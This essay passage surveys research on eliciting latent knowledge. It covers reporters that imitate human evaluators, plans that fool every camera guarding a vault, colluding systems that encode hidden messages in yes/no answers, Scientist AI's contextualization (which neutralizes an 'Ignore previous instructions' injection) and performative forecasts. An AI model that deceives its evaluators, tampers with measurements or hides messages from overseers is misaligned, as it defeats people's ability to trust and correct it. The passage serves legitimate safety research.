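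The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world using the same variables. *Eliciting latent knowledge* treats a mismatch between their variables as a central difficulty, so this assumption may make the problem easier than it really is. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that only answer questions, including Scientist AI, a proposed design that labels statements as claims and infers the facts behind them.

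### Outcome records and instruments as evaluators

In a mixture of outcomes and human text, the evaluator $E$ is what happened for questions with a recorded outcome, and what people wrote for the rest. The evaluation simulator for the whole mixture is therefore a model that tells the truth about libraries, which have recorded outcomes, and repeats the usual hopeful answer about swimming pools, which don't.

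If the developer keeps the human answers about pools in the training data without marking them as opinions, the model can learn their errors, and giving the hopeful answer lowers the loss. Training the model to answer questions only from recorded outcomes helps because the hopeful answer no longer has this advantage, but the hopeful rule for pools still fits the data as well as the correct one.

An outcome record can make a hidden fact checkable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could check an answer about Neptune's position by observation until 1846, when Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree.

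But instruments used as evaluators can also be wrong. In another of their examples, a weather station's wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind". If a different station's readings determine the reward, a capable model that learns of the fault will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. If the jammed gauge determines the reward, the answer that earns the most reward is "no wind", even in a gale.

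The council's nearest equivalent to a gauge is a building inspection. Suppose contractors cut corners on 20 of 100 projects and inspectors find 8 of them. A model trained on inspection reports will learn a rate of 8%, which is perfectly calibrated for reports but less than half the real rate. Or suppose invoices show that one contractor bought too little cement, and plaster hides all his concrete from inspectors. The model might estimate a 90% chance that he cut corners but only a 20% chance of a bad report. Training on reports then rewards it for saying that the work is sound.

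The danger is greater when a system also chooses actions by the measurements it predicts they will produce. Suppose among a million plans for the vault, 10 protect the diamond and 100 let a thief take it while the camera still shows it in place. All 110 look equally good on video, so a system that picks one at random will pick a theft 91% of the time.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on the sensors, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools all of them. They would also rather the owners didn't have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

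### Whether training favours one over the other

The theorem about perfect labels assumes that training doesn't favor answering truthfully over predicting the answer a person would give, but a developer could try to make it do so. Christiano and colleagues looked for properties of the human simulator that a training procedure could penalize. They discuss each idea as a game in which one side proposes a method and the other describes a plausible case where it fails. They reject a method if there is even one such case, because they want a method that works however capable AI systems become.

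A natural first step is to penalize complexity, which favours the translator when the predictor is small. The simulator has to contain a person's whole way of reasoning about the world, whereas the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. But the translator's description might grow with the predictor, while the simulator's doesn't. If the predictor described everything in terms of atoms, for example, the rule for counting people in a room could be very long.

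They found penalizing computing time more promising. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already calculated, while the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the start. The penalty fails if the training questions need only easy reasoning, but they couldn't rule out a set of questions hard enough to favour the translator.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000. One winning idea was that honest answers should change gradually. Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone after both. The simulator's answer changes on the tenth, and a developer could penalize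 such sudden changes.

It is hard to measure how similar two situations are. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change the model's internal state, even though the situation described would be very different. An honest reporter's answers would then change more than those of a simulator, which predicts what a person would say.

Several other entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI system, since true answers should be more useful than what a person would guess. But the two systems could develop a code in which the reporter uses "yes" and "no" to pass on unrelated information whenever people don't know the answer to a question.

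These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how often training would produce the simulator. Looking at what real networks learn is a better way to estimate that. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If "what is true" is already a simple pattern for a pretrained model, the model might learn that pattern and ignore the occasional wrong label.

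Harris and colleagues support this with 2023 experiments in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weak models' mistakes, and more of them after extra training on material related to the task. That is encouraging, because the strong models had no access to the correct answers. But they still copied some of the mistakes, and Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to be the hardest to avoid, since these are simple patterns too.

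It is also hard to rely on pretraining to favour the truth, because Wen and colleagues found that models switch between what is true and what sounds true.

### Tests on harder questions

To test whether a model has become a human simulator, researchers can train it on questions people can check, then ask it harder ones whose answers only the researchers know. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provided test cases for one version of the problem, in which all the measurements look good and a detector has to tell whether the result is real or the measurements were tampered with. It recommended using such cases to test any method for controlling how models generalize, and called for better benchmarks.

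*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on only Alice's easy questions. These probes could, to a significant extent, pick out the true answers to Bob's hard questions, even though the model itself answered those wrongly.

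This is some of the best evidence that a model can contain the truth while giving a different answer, and that easy questions can be enough to find that truth. The impossibility theorem does not apply here, because it concerns training that depends only on behaviour. But the researchers built the errors into the model and used a name to trigger them. A model that learned people's mistakes from ordinary text might not separate them from the truth as clearly.

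Later studies differ on how well training on easy questions prepares a model for hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) contrasts a 2024 finding by Hase and colleagues, that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data on hard tests, with a 2025 finding by Pikus and colleagues that the hardest examples brought the largest gains and easy ones very little. Neither finding settles whether a model trained on easy questions will answer hard ones truthfully or predict what a person would say, because people can still check the answers to some hard questions. They can check a hard sum, for example, so a model that gets it wrong may just be bad at arithmetic. The human simulator, by contrast, fails on questions where the model has the answer and people would get it wrong.

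Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that many earlier tests were too easy in other ways. The usual test data contain no feature more prominent than truth, have equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions to which the model can give a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages and used them to test methods that train on easy questions and methods that use no outside labels. No method performed reliably well on any of the three problems, and combining methods helped only partly.

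The council's questions would probably have all three problems. What the councillors hope to hear may stand out more than the truth. Most inspection reports say the work is sound. If a builder used a cheaper but legal material, there may be no definite answer to whether they cut corners.

Harris and colleagues instead tell the model in each training prompt how good the evaluator is. After training, the user asks for an answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a user proposed the answer to a one-digit addition and the model had to say whether it was right. If the proposed answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. The value of $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt described how easily the evaluator was swayed.

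When the label then described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, the rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Models trained with shuffled labels did no better than those trained without any, so the improvement depended on the labels being accurate. But the improvement was unreliable, because three of the nine training runs produced models that still tended to agree as the original model did.

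The test was also easier than it looks, because training had already rewarded truthful answers under the stricter labels. Whenever $s$ was below 1, pointing out a wrong sum received a higher reward than agreeing with it, so the model only had to continue that pattern. A harder test would keep $s$ above 1 throughout training, so that agreeing always received the higher reward, and then prompt the model with the strict evaluator's label.

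Their other experiment comes closer to that. They trained a model on political writing that was all slanted, with each piece labelled progressive or conservative, and then prompted it with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An automatic judge rated 64.8% of the answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same writing without labels. However, the original model had scored 82.0% before this training. The new label may therefore have brought back some of the model's earlier behaviour, rather than the model inferring from slanted examples what an unbiased answer would be.

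## Labelling statements as claims and inferring the facts behind them

If a builder writes "The walls are sound", a model trained on that sentence learns to write it too. A developer could instead train the model on the record "The builder wrote that the walls are sound", which is true whatever state the walls are in. To predict such records well, the model has to infer why builders write what they do. A builder might write that the walls are sound because they are, or because the final payment is still due.

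Scientist AI, a design from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would treat nearly all training text this way. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system that explains what it observes instead of imitating or pleasing people. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio, who is scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

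### From a statement to a record

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design formally. The first step, contextualization, rewrites every source as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that somebody said or wrote something, along with who, where and when.

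| Source | Training record | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| A program prints 42 | The program's output was 42 | Factual observation |
| The Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward | The society made this claim in 2025 | Communication act |
| Yoshua writes "Red is the best color" | Yoshua wrote "Red is the best color" | Communication act |
| A builder writes "The walls are sound" | The builder wrote "The walls are sound" | Communication act |

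All four records are true, although one of the quoted statements is false and another only expresses a preference. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes the method as turning things we are not sure are true into things we are sure are true. The method also turns an instruction hidden in a document, such as "Ignore previous instructions", into a record that somebody wrote those words, which gives the model no reason to obey them.

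Claims and facts are easy to tell apart in the table but harder to tell apart in a real archive. The default is to treat a source as a communication act, so a strict developer would enter even the council's completion dates as claims, because a clerk wrote them down. This would do little harm if the model learned that clerks are nearly always right about dates. But Bengio and colleagues want to enter scientific theories as claims that scientists have made, and yet they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. Somebody has to decide when a theory has become a fact, and the model will take that decision as given.

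Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm. They expect occasional mistakes and suggest checking the data for suspicious records and making the system more cautious where its data may be wrong.

### How a claim becomes evidence

The model then has to explain the records, and whenever somebody asserts X, the possible explanations must include "X is true". Since the builder's letter doesn't establish whether the walls are sound, "the walls are sound" is a latent variable, an unrecorded quantity that the model infers to explain the recorded data.

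One component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record, such as "The walls are sound" or "The builder needs the money". Another, the Predictor, gives each statement a probability and uses the statements to predict the record. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is lowest when the Predictor's probabilities equal the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating some initial probabilities on all the records by Bayes' rule.

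A small example shows why the latent variable is useful. Suppose X is as likely to be true as false, and each of three independent authors asserts X with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The first author therefore asserts it with probability

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.6.$$

Once the first author asserts X, the probability that X is true rises to 75%, and the probability that the second author will assert it rises from 60% to 75%. If he does, the probability that the third author will assert it rises to 84%. A model that ignored the possible fact behind the claims would keep predicting 60%. Its loss on the third author's assertion would be 0.51, compared with 0.17 for a model that inferred the fact. Training can therefore reward a model for estimating whether X is true, even if no record ever establishes whether it is.

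When all three have asserted X, the odds that it is true are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^3=27,$$

or a probability of 96%. A user can now ask two different questions. If she asks in the factual form whether X is true, the answer is 96%. If she asks whether a fourth author would assert X, the answer is 88%. An ordinary language model has no separate form for the first question.

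The answer depends on how the authors came to agree. If the second and third copied the first, their statements add nothing, and the probability is 75%. If there is an even chance that they copied, the probability is 83%. This is closer to 75% than to 96% because copying guarantees agreement, so the agreement is some evidence of copying. Authors, dates and places in the records could help the model work out who copied whom.

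Bengio gives a similar example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Even if many people told the model that the Earth is flat, it need not conclude that they are right. Given everything else in the data about the planet, a better explanation is that these people belong to a group that shares a false belief.

### What outcome records add

The model needs data to estimate the 0.9 and 0.3 in the example. Suppose engineers have drilled into 200 walls and found 100 sound and 100 faulty. Before the tests, the builders had described 90 of the sound walls and 30 of the faulty ones as sound. The model can use these rates for a wall that nobody has drilled into, and three independent assurances that it is sound would again give a 96% probability that it is.

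Suppose the builders had also described 90 of the faulty walls as sound. Their assurances would then be equally common for both kinds of wall, so the odds would be multiplied by $(0.9/0.9)^3=1$ and the answer would return to 50%. Drilling results from other walls would have lowered the model's answer about an untested wall from 96% to 50%.

This explains more specifically how outcome data could affect predictions about unrecorded cases than adding the data to a mixture does. A model trained on a mixture could correct people's optimism about libraries and roads but still repeat it about swimming pools, if there were no pool records to contradict it. The Scientist AI design assigns higher initial probabilities to shorter descriptions of the world, and "Builders are too optimistic" is shorter than "Builders are too optimistic except about pools". If the exception takes 10 extra bits to describe,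 and each bit halves the initial probability, the simpler rule starts out about 1,000 times as likely. A few records of pools finished on time could still outweigh that advantage.

Text alone may not be enough for a model to work out which walls are sound. From thousands of building letters, it could learn that there are two sorts of wall, one that builders usually call sound and one that they seldom do. But the letters would look the same if builders were covering up bad work and the walls they usually called sound were the faulty ones. Three assurances would then mean a 4% chance that the wall was sound instead of 96%. Other text would usually help the model decide between these possibilities, but the results of drilling into a few walls would be more direct evidence.

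A shared source causes a similar problem. If all the builders have read the same optimistic guide, "the guide recommends saying this" may predict their letters as well as "the walls are sound" does. Both are facts about the world, and the model could include both, but the more of the builders' agreement the guide explains, the less evidence their letters provide about the walls.

The drilling results could also mislead the model if people behave differently when they expect a check. Suppose builders call 30% of faulty walls sound when they know that an engineer is coming, but 80% when they know that nobody is. Three assurances about an unchecked wall then give a probability of

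$$\frac{(0.9/0.8)^3}{1+(0.9/0.8)^3}=59\%,$$

while a model that used the rates from checked walls would still answer 96%.

Bengio and colleagues include variables that represent which statements ended up in the data, so in principle the model can reason about selection too. It might infer that engineers drill mostly into walls that look suspicious, or that newspapers seldom report an uneventful opening. But it needs evidence about how the selection worked. Their accuracy argument assumes that a growing dataset comes to reveal as much about how the world works as all observable facts together would. They count people's intentions among the things nobody can observe, for which the model can at most give a probability.

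### The assumptions about facts and language

The approach depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will typically give facts about the world a central role. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually cause beliefs, which in turn cause statements. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact helps explain a laboratory report, a warning label and a worried letter from a customer. A model that only imitated each kind of document would have to learn separately what each one tends to contain. Facts also constrain one another in a way that statements don't, since people can contradict each other.

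This argument is strong for poisons, because people who are wrong about them tend to discover their mistake. It is weaker for claims that people would make whatever the facts were. A contractor who cut corners and one who did not may write the same letter, and then the state of the walls does little to explain it. Because the letter is then weak evidence, the model should stay close to its starting probability, which would not help the council much.

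The assumption also doesn't require that claims are usually true. People write that a broken mirror brings bad luck because there is a superstition about it. A model that found this explanation could predict these claims perfectly and still answer, in the factual form, that breaking a mirror has no effect on anyone's luck.

The second assumption is that questions in the factual form will keep their ordinary meaning in fields with no direct observations. The model might see millions of program outputs marked as facts, but for much of history and psychology it has only what people wrote. Requiring it to consider "X is true" behind every claim gives it practice with the factual form in those fields. But this doesn't by itself ensure that "The minister wanted to resign" is about what the minister wanted, and the sentence could come to mean something like "Informed people think the minister wanted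 to resign".

Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with whatever follows from it, and with measurements and claims from many sources. A model that gave it some other meaning would have to keep that meaning consistent everywhere, which would usually make its explanations longer. This seems a good argument against a bizarre meaning, but it is less convincing against the meaning "what informed people think", which also survives translation and paraphrase and differs from the truth only where informed people are wrong. Outcomes that surprised the experts would be especially useful because the two meanings give different answers in those cases.

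Bengio and colleagues argue that the design can predict text as well as an ordinary language model, since a user could recover the next-word probabilities by asking about suitable statements. The model would therefore also contain a description of how people answer questions. The safeguard is that training does not encourage the model to use that description when a question is in the factual form.

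Bengio and colleagues treat both assumptions as premises that developers should test in any real system. They suggest asking about the same claim in both forms, translating and rewording questions, and checking whether the model's answers to contradictory statements are consistent. Examining the explanations the Explainer proposes would also help. They don't plan to start from an existing language model, because they want their model to learn the factual form from contextualized data, but they say experiments that do start from one could still provide evidence about the approach.

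Bengio and colleagues also prove that, with enough computation, the Predictor is overconfident on a vanishingly small share of the questions users ask. Overconfident here means giving a probability above 95% when the Bayesian posterior is below 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on those questions, which is most of what one would want it to establish. The posterior itself can also be wrong if the data are poor. They call a model honest if its answers depend only on its starting probabilities and its data, not on the effects of those answers, so an honest model can still be mistaken.

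### Whether the impossibility results apply

Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility results also apply to Scientist AI, but how far they apply depends on what counts as the evaluator in this design. Under contextualization, nobody marks the model's answer to "Are the walls sound?" as right for agreeing with a builder. The model has to explain the builder's statement, and it would gain nothing by mistaking that statement for the truth. This removes the most direct incentive to repeat human mistakes.

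Whoever enters facts into the training data is acting as an evaluator. If a developer enters inspection reports as factual observations, "The walls have no defects" would come to mean that an inspector would find none. Entering each report as a claim by the inspector avoids this problem but leaves the model fewer facts to learn from.

For questions with no factual records at all, the relevant theorem covers only training that favours none of the capable models over the others. Bengio and colleagues propose training that does favour some of them, because it gives short explanations higher starting probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't refute their design, but the design relies on the short explanations being the true ones, and neither paper tests that. The two groups have similar views on this. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers, and Bengio and colleagues accept that they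 have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In particular, the network could hold beliefs that never appear in any statement the Explainer proposes.

### Teaching a model which source to trust

The experiment closest to the example of the builders' assurances comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on questions about famous people, but replaced each person's name with a made-up one. A typical question was what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Other training examples stated who the names referred to, for instance that xyz was Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources. One source was always right, meaning that its statements agreed with the answers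 to the training questions, and the other was always wrong.

The questions and answers served as outcome records and the statements as claims. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new statements from both sources about new made-up names, without any questions that would reveal whether the statements were right. When tested on questions about those names, the model relied more on the new statements from the source that had been right before. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, since the training loss was essentially the same for both sources.

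This is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to apply a source's track record to claims nobody has checked. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with size, which is encouraging for the much larger models developers now use.

Other results fit less well with Bayes' rule. In the first stage, the model absorbed some of the unreliable source's statements even though they made its answers slightly worse than no statements would have. In one test, it also relied more on a new source than on the source with a perfect record, whereas a sensible reader would do the opposite. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages of training.

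They also varied how often each source was right. When the better source was right about most names, the model tended to believe it even about a name for which the training answers showed it was wrong. Word order in the statements also mattered. The model learned which source to trust when the real name came last, but when the real name came earlier, it did not show this in the test that asked directly who a made-up name referred to. The order would not matter to a person who understood the statements as claims about who was who.

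The 2025 experiments on metadata, which put web addresses before the texts used in pretraining, also showed models where each text came from. But the models still learned to produce the text that followed, with no separate variable for whether it was true. The experiments are therefore closer to adding a source marker than to contextualization.

### Documents marked as false

Contextualization would fail if a model that learned "Somebody wrote X" also came to believe X. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a version of this failure. The researchers trained language models on artificial documents that treated a false claim as true. Each document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false, but the models came to believe the claim anyway. Clear signs that the documents were false weakened the belief only for the most egregious falsehoods.

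The models understood the warning. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the warning and recognized that the content was false. They either failed to use this ability during training or used it and absorbed the content regardless. But when the researchers told a model to pretend that the document was true, and trained it to do so, the training no longer implanted the belief effectively. Perhaps pretending gave the model another way to account for the text, so it could predict the document without changing its view of the world.

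These results count against putting "Somebody claimed that" in front of every document and continuing to train an ordinary language model. The label would be clear to the model but might still have little effect on what it came to believe. The results don't directly test Scientist AI, a more expensive plan to train a new model from the start to estimate whether statements are true.

A marker for facts seems easier to teach. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept false facts in a marked part of the prompt, 100 training facts produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement that 10,000 did. They also measured internal signs that the model was treating a statement as false. For false statements in the marked part, these signs were near zero, and far weaker than when the original model rejected the same statements.

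A model can therefore learn that a certain form marks a statement as true, and can apply this to statements it has never seen. Scientist AI needs this for its factual records, but it also needs the model to give a probability when a question is put in the same form. A model that treated every statement in that form as true would answer that the walls were sound whenever it was asked whether they were.

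Working with statements also requires a model to handle negation, since the probabilities of "The walls are sound" and "The walls are not sound" have to add up to 1. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models failed at a simpler task. In 37% to 71% of cases, they gave the same answer to a question and its negation, such as "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Further training reduced these failures. The study tested how models answer questions, rather than what they learn from labelled documents, but it suggests that developers can't assume models will follow the logic of true and false statements.

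### A first version

In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that developers could use the same raw data as for current models and change only how they present it and the training objective. He wanted to show on a small scale, perhaps by fine-tuning existing models, that the method improves honesty without making models less capable. A full-scale version would need more computing power than LawZero could afford.

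The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether somebody could train a "really scrappy" version within months. He suggested having language models label who said what and produce a list of verified facts, limited at first to things 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan, and that the mathematical guarantees probably wouldn't apply to such a system.

A list of widely accepted truths would rest on human judgment, convenient as it would be. A Scientist AI that learned its factual form only from obvious truths could end up judging statements by how plausible they sound, as some of the models tested by Wen and colleagues did. Adding measurements that contradicted most people's expectations, such as the opening dates of libraries that everyone had thought would open on time, would discourage this.

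## Predictions that affect the outcomes they are trained on

One advantage of training a model on the opening dates of past libraries is that its predictions can't change them, whereas they can change future opening dates. If a council publishes the model's forecast that a new library will open six months late, the contractor may move workers to a more urgent site, and this may cause the predicted delay. A model trained on that opening date would learn partly about building and partly about the effect of its own forecast.

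A model's predictions can affect training text in the same way. People write new text after reading the predictions, and a developer may collect that text for the next model. The predictions can't affect the model's own training text, because that text existed before the model did.

### Forecasts that come true because somebody made them

A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the chance of the event it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues formalized the idea in 2020, but it is much older. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes an argument by the economist Oskar Morgenstern that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described, and so invalidate itself. Machine learning usually assumes that predictions don't affect the data. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative predictions occur whenever a model's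 predictions concern people, though this can't be true of forecasts that nobody sees or acts on.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is under 50%, because its depositors stay calm. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 80%. Forecasts of 5% and 80% would then each match the chance of failure once published. A forecast that matches the real chance $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, where lower is better. This is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.16 for the 80% forecast, so rewarding accuracy favours the 5% forecast, which also leads to the better outcome. But if a rush of withdrawals made failure 99% certain, a 99% forecast would score 0.0099, and the same reward would favour the forecast that makes the bank likely to fail.

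Whether training pushes a model towards one future depends on how the developer uses the outcomes. Suppose the developer publishes the model's forecasts for many such banks and then retrains it on what happened. If the model first forecasts a 60% chance of failure, 80% of the banks fail, so retraining moves the forecast to 80%, where it stays. If it first forecasts 30%, retraining moves the forecast to 5%, where it stays. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) calls forecasts like the 80% and 5% here performatively stable, meaning that no alternative forecast scores better on the outcomes they produced. This kind of retraining doesn't favour either future, because the result depends on the initial forecast.

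If a developer publishes forecasts from several models and keeps the model with the best score, the selection favours forecasts that change outcomes in ways that improve their scores, because each model's score includes the effects of its own forecasts. Reinforcement learning may or may not reward these effects. If the training program scores several forecasts about one bank against the same outcome, comparing the scores provides no information about the forecasts' effects. The reward does include those effects if the program publishes each forecast about a different bank and scores it on what happens to that bank.

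### Accurate forecasts that don't match the outcome

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because a forecaster normally can't change the event's probability. If publishing a forecast $f$ gives the event a probability $q(f)$, the expected score is

$$(f-q(f))^2+q(f)\bigl(1-q(f)\bigr),$$

and the forecaster can now affect both terms. Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that proper scoring rules need not reward self-consistent forecasts, meaning forecasts with $f=q(f)$.

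For example, suppose a bank's chance of failing is 15% plus a quarter of the published forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 20%, since $0.15+0.25\times0.20=0.20$, and its expected score is 0.16. A forecast of 5% gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.149, although about 16% of such banks would then fail. Understating the risk makes the forecast less accurate as a probability, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, and the second effect on the score is larger.

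People often predict an outcome so that they can prevent it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) mentions models that monitor patients in intensive care and give warnings that should prompt staff to reduce the predicted risk. Suppose patients with a certain reading deteriorate 40% of the time without extra care and 10% with it, and staff provide that care whenever the model predicts a risk of at least 25%. The model predicts 40% for these patients, so staff provide the care and only 10% of them deteriorate. After retraining on those patients' records, the model predicts 10%, so staff stop providing the extra care and the rate returns to 40%.

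No single forecast is self-consistent in this hospital. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that such a forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The resulting chance can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range. The hospital doesn't meet the continuity condition because the risk jumps when the forecast reaches 25%.

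Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always avoid this problem by randomizing, and can efficiently find a way to do so. The hospital's model could predict 24.9% for half the patients, chosen at random, and 25.1% for the rest. Half would get extra care and 25% of all patients would deteriorate, so the forecasts would be calibrated if the two figures are treated as the same. But half the patients would miss out on the extra care for no medical reason.

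Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can be the least accurate one available. Suppose any forecast below 50% that a bank will fail saves it, any forecast above 50% ruins it, and a forecast of exactly 50% gives it an even chance of surviving. The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its expected squared error is 0.25, which is worse than that of any other forecast. A forecast of 40%, for example, has an error of only 0.16, because the bank then always survives.

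*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that accuracy can be a "paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions. In the hospital, always predicting 25% gives the best possible Brier score, although only 10% of patients then deteriorate. This prediction happens to get every patient the extra care, but the score would be the same if the care had side effects worse than the deterioration it prevented.

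### What repeated retraining learns

Developers routinely retrain models on new records, so the effects of one forecast can enter the training data for the next. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a case in which the average outcome equals $s$, a part that doesn't depend on the model, plus $\beta$ times the published forecast. Suppose a library would open 4 months late if the model predicted no delay, and each predicted month of delay adds half a month because the contractor relaxes. If the model starts by predicting no delay, retraining gives forecasts of 4, 6 and 7 months that approach 8. Half of the final delay is then due to the forecast, but you couldn't tell this from the final records alone.

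A developer who kept the earlier forecasts could work out what the delay would be without any forecast. The forecast rose by 4 months and then by 2, so $\beta$ is $2/4=0.5$ and that delay is 4 months. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough for this calculation. The proof assumes enough data to remove random variation, and the method can fail if the influence of forecasts changes over time.

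If each predicted month added 1.5 months instead, the forecasts would grow without limit, from 4 to 10 to 19. Hardt's remedy is to penalize large forecasts by adding $\delta f^2$ to the squared error. Retraining then gives

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+\beta f_t}{1+\delta},$$

which settles down whenever $\beta$ is between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$. With a $\delta$ of 2, the library forecast settles at 2.7 months, although the actual delay is then 8. The forecasts are still useful for comparing projects, because a project with twice the underlying delay gets twice the forecast. If forecasts influence some projects more than others, though, even the comparison can be wrong.

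### Keeping forecasts away from the outcomes

The simplest remedy is to train only on events that the model's forecasts could not affect. Live training on tomorrow's news meets this condition if the developer keeps the forecasts private until the outcomes are known. But the model then gets no direct evidence of what happens when people read its forecasts. It could learn how often banks fail when nobody is forecasting their failure, but not what happens after someone publishes a 60% chance of failure. Old records are not always safe either. If the hospital has used an earlier model for years, its records already include the effects of that model's warnings.

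Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a counterfactual oracle, a system that answers questions but earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. After the system answers, a random device decides whether to show people the answer or withhold it. If the device withholds it, the developer waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. The best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer, because the system earns nothing by influencing readers.

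In the hospital, such a system would predict 40%, the risk without extra care, which is what staff need to know. According to *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, warning models can be regarded as predicting what the risk would be if they had not been deployed. But the training data has to come from patients whose staff receive no warning. If the hospital withheld warnings for 1% of 10,000 patients, 100 patients would get no extra care, and about 30 more of them would deteriorate than if staff had been warned. Withholding warnings only for patients who seemed safe would bias the records, much as judges' decisions bias court records.

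The oracle's answer can also stop being true once people read it. Suppose a weak bank has a 60% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle correctly answers 60%, newspapers print it, and depositors then withdraw enough money to raise the chance to 80%.

Random choices are also necessary when forecasts determine a decision. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option, and someone chooses an option based on those forecasts. Suppose contractor A has a 10% chance of finishing the library on time and contractor B has a 60% chance. If a forecaster who knows this reports it honestly, the council hires B, and her expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If she says that B has only a 5% chance, the council hires A, her expected score improves to 0.09, and her false forecast about B is never tested.

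Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that decision markets need some random actions to make honest forecasting reliably pay. Suppose the council hires the contractor with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. It then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the choice it made. With $\pi_a$ for the probability of choosing contractor $a$ and $S_a$ for the expected score on that contractor, her overall expected score is

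$$\sum_a \pi_a\times\frac{S_a}{\pi_a}=\sum_a S_a.$$

Her forecasts no longer affect how much each contractor counts. Honesty gives a total of 0.33 and the lie 0.63, so honesty is now better. The drawback is that the council deliberately hires the worse contractor one time in ten. It could do so one time in a hundred, but it would then have to multiply those rare scores by 100, and the results would be much noisier.

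### Training without rewards for consequences

Scientist AI, the design that records most statements as claims, uses consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of using the model's predictions. Bengio and colleagues would train each version on a fixed set of records. The developer couldn't reward a prediction for its effects or choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release, because their predictions could have influenced the outcomes used to score them. The model could still learn to predict the effects of its forecasts, as it does for any other action.

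A separate program would then decide what to publish. It would query the model about the effect of publishing a given forecast, and look for a forecast that remains correct after that effect. For the bank, it would find both 5% and 80%, and would have to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. The rule still expresses a preference between futures, but the developer has to state it openly. If no forecast is self-consistent, the program can publish one that comes close or decline to answer.

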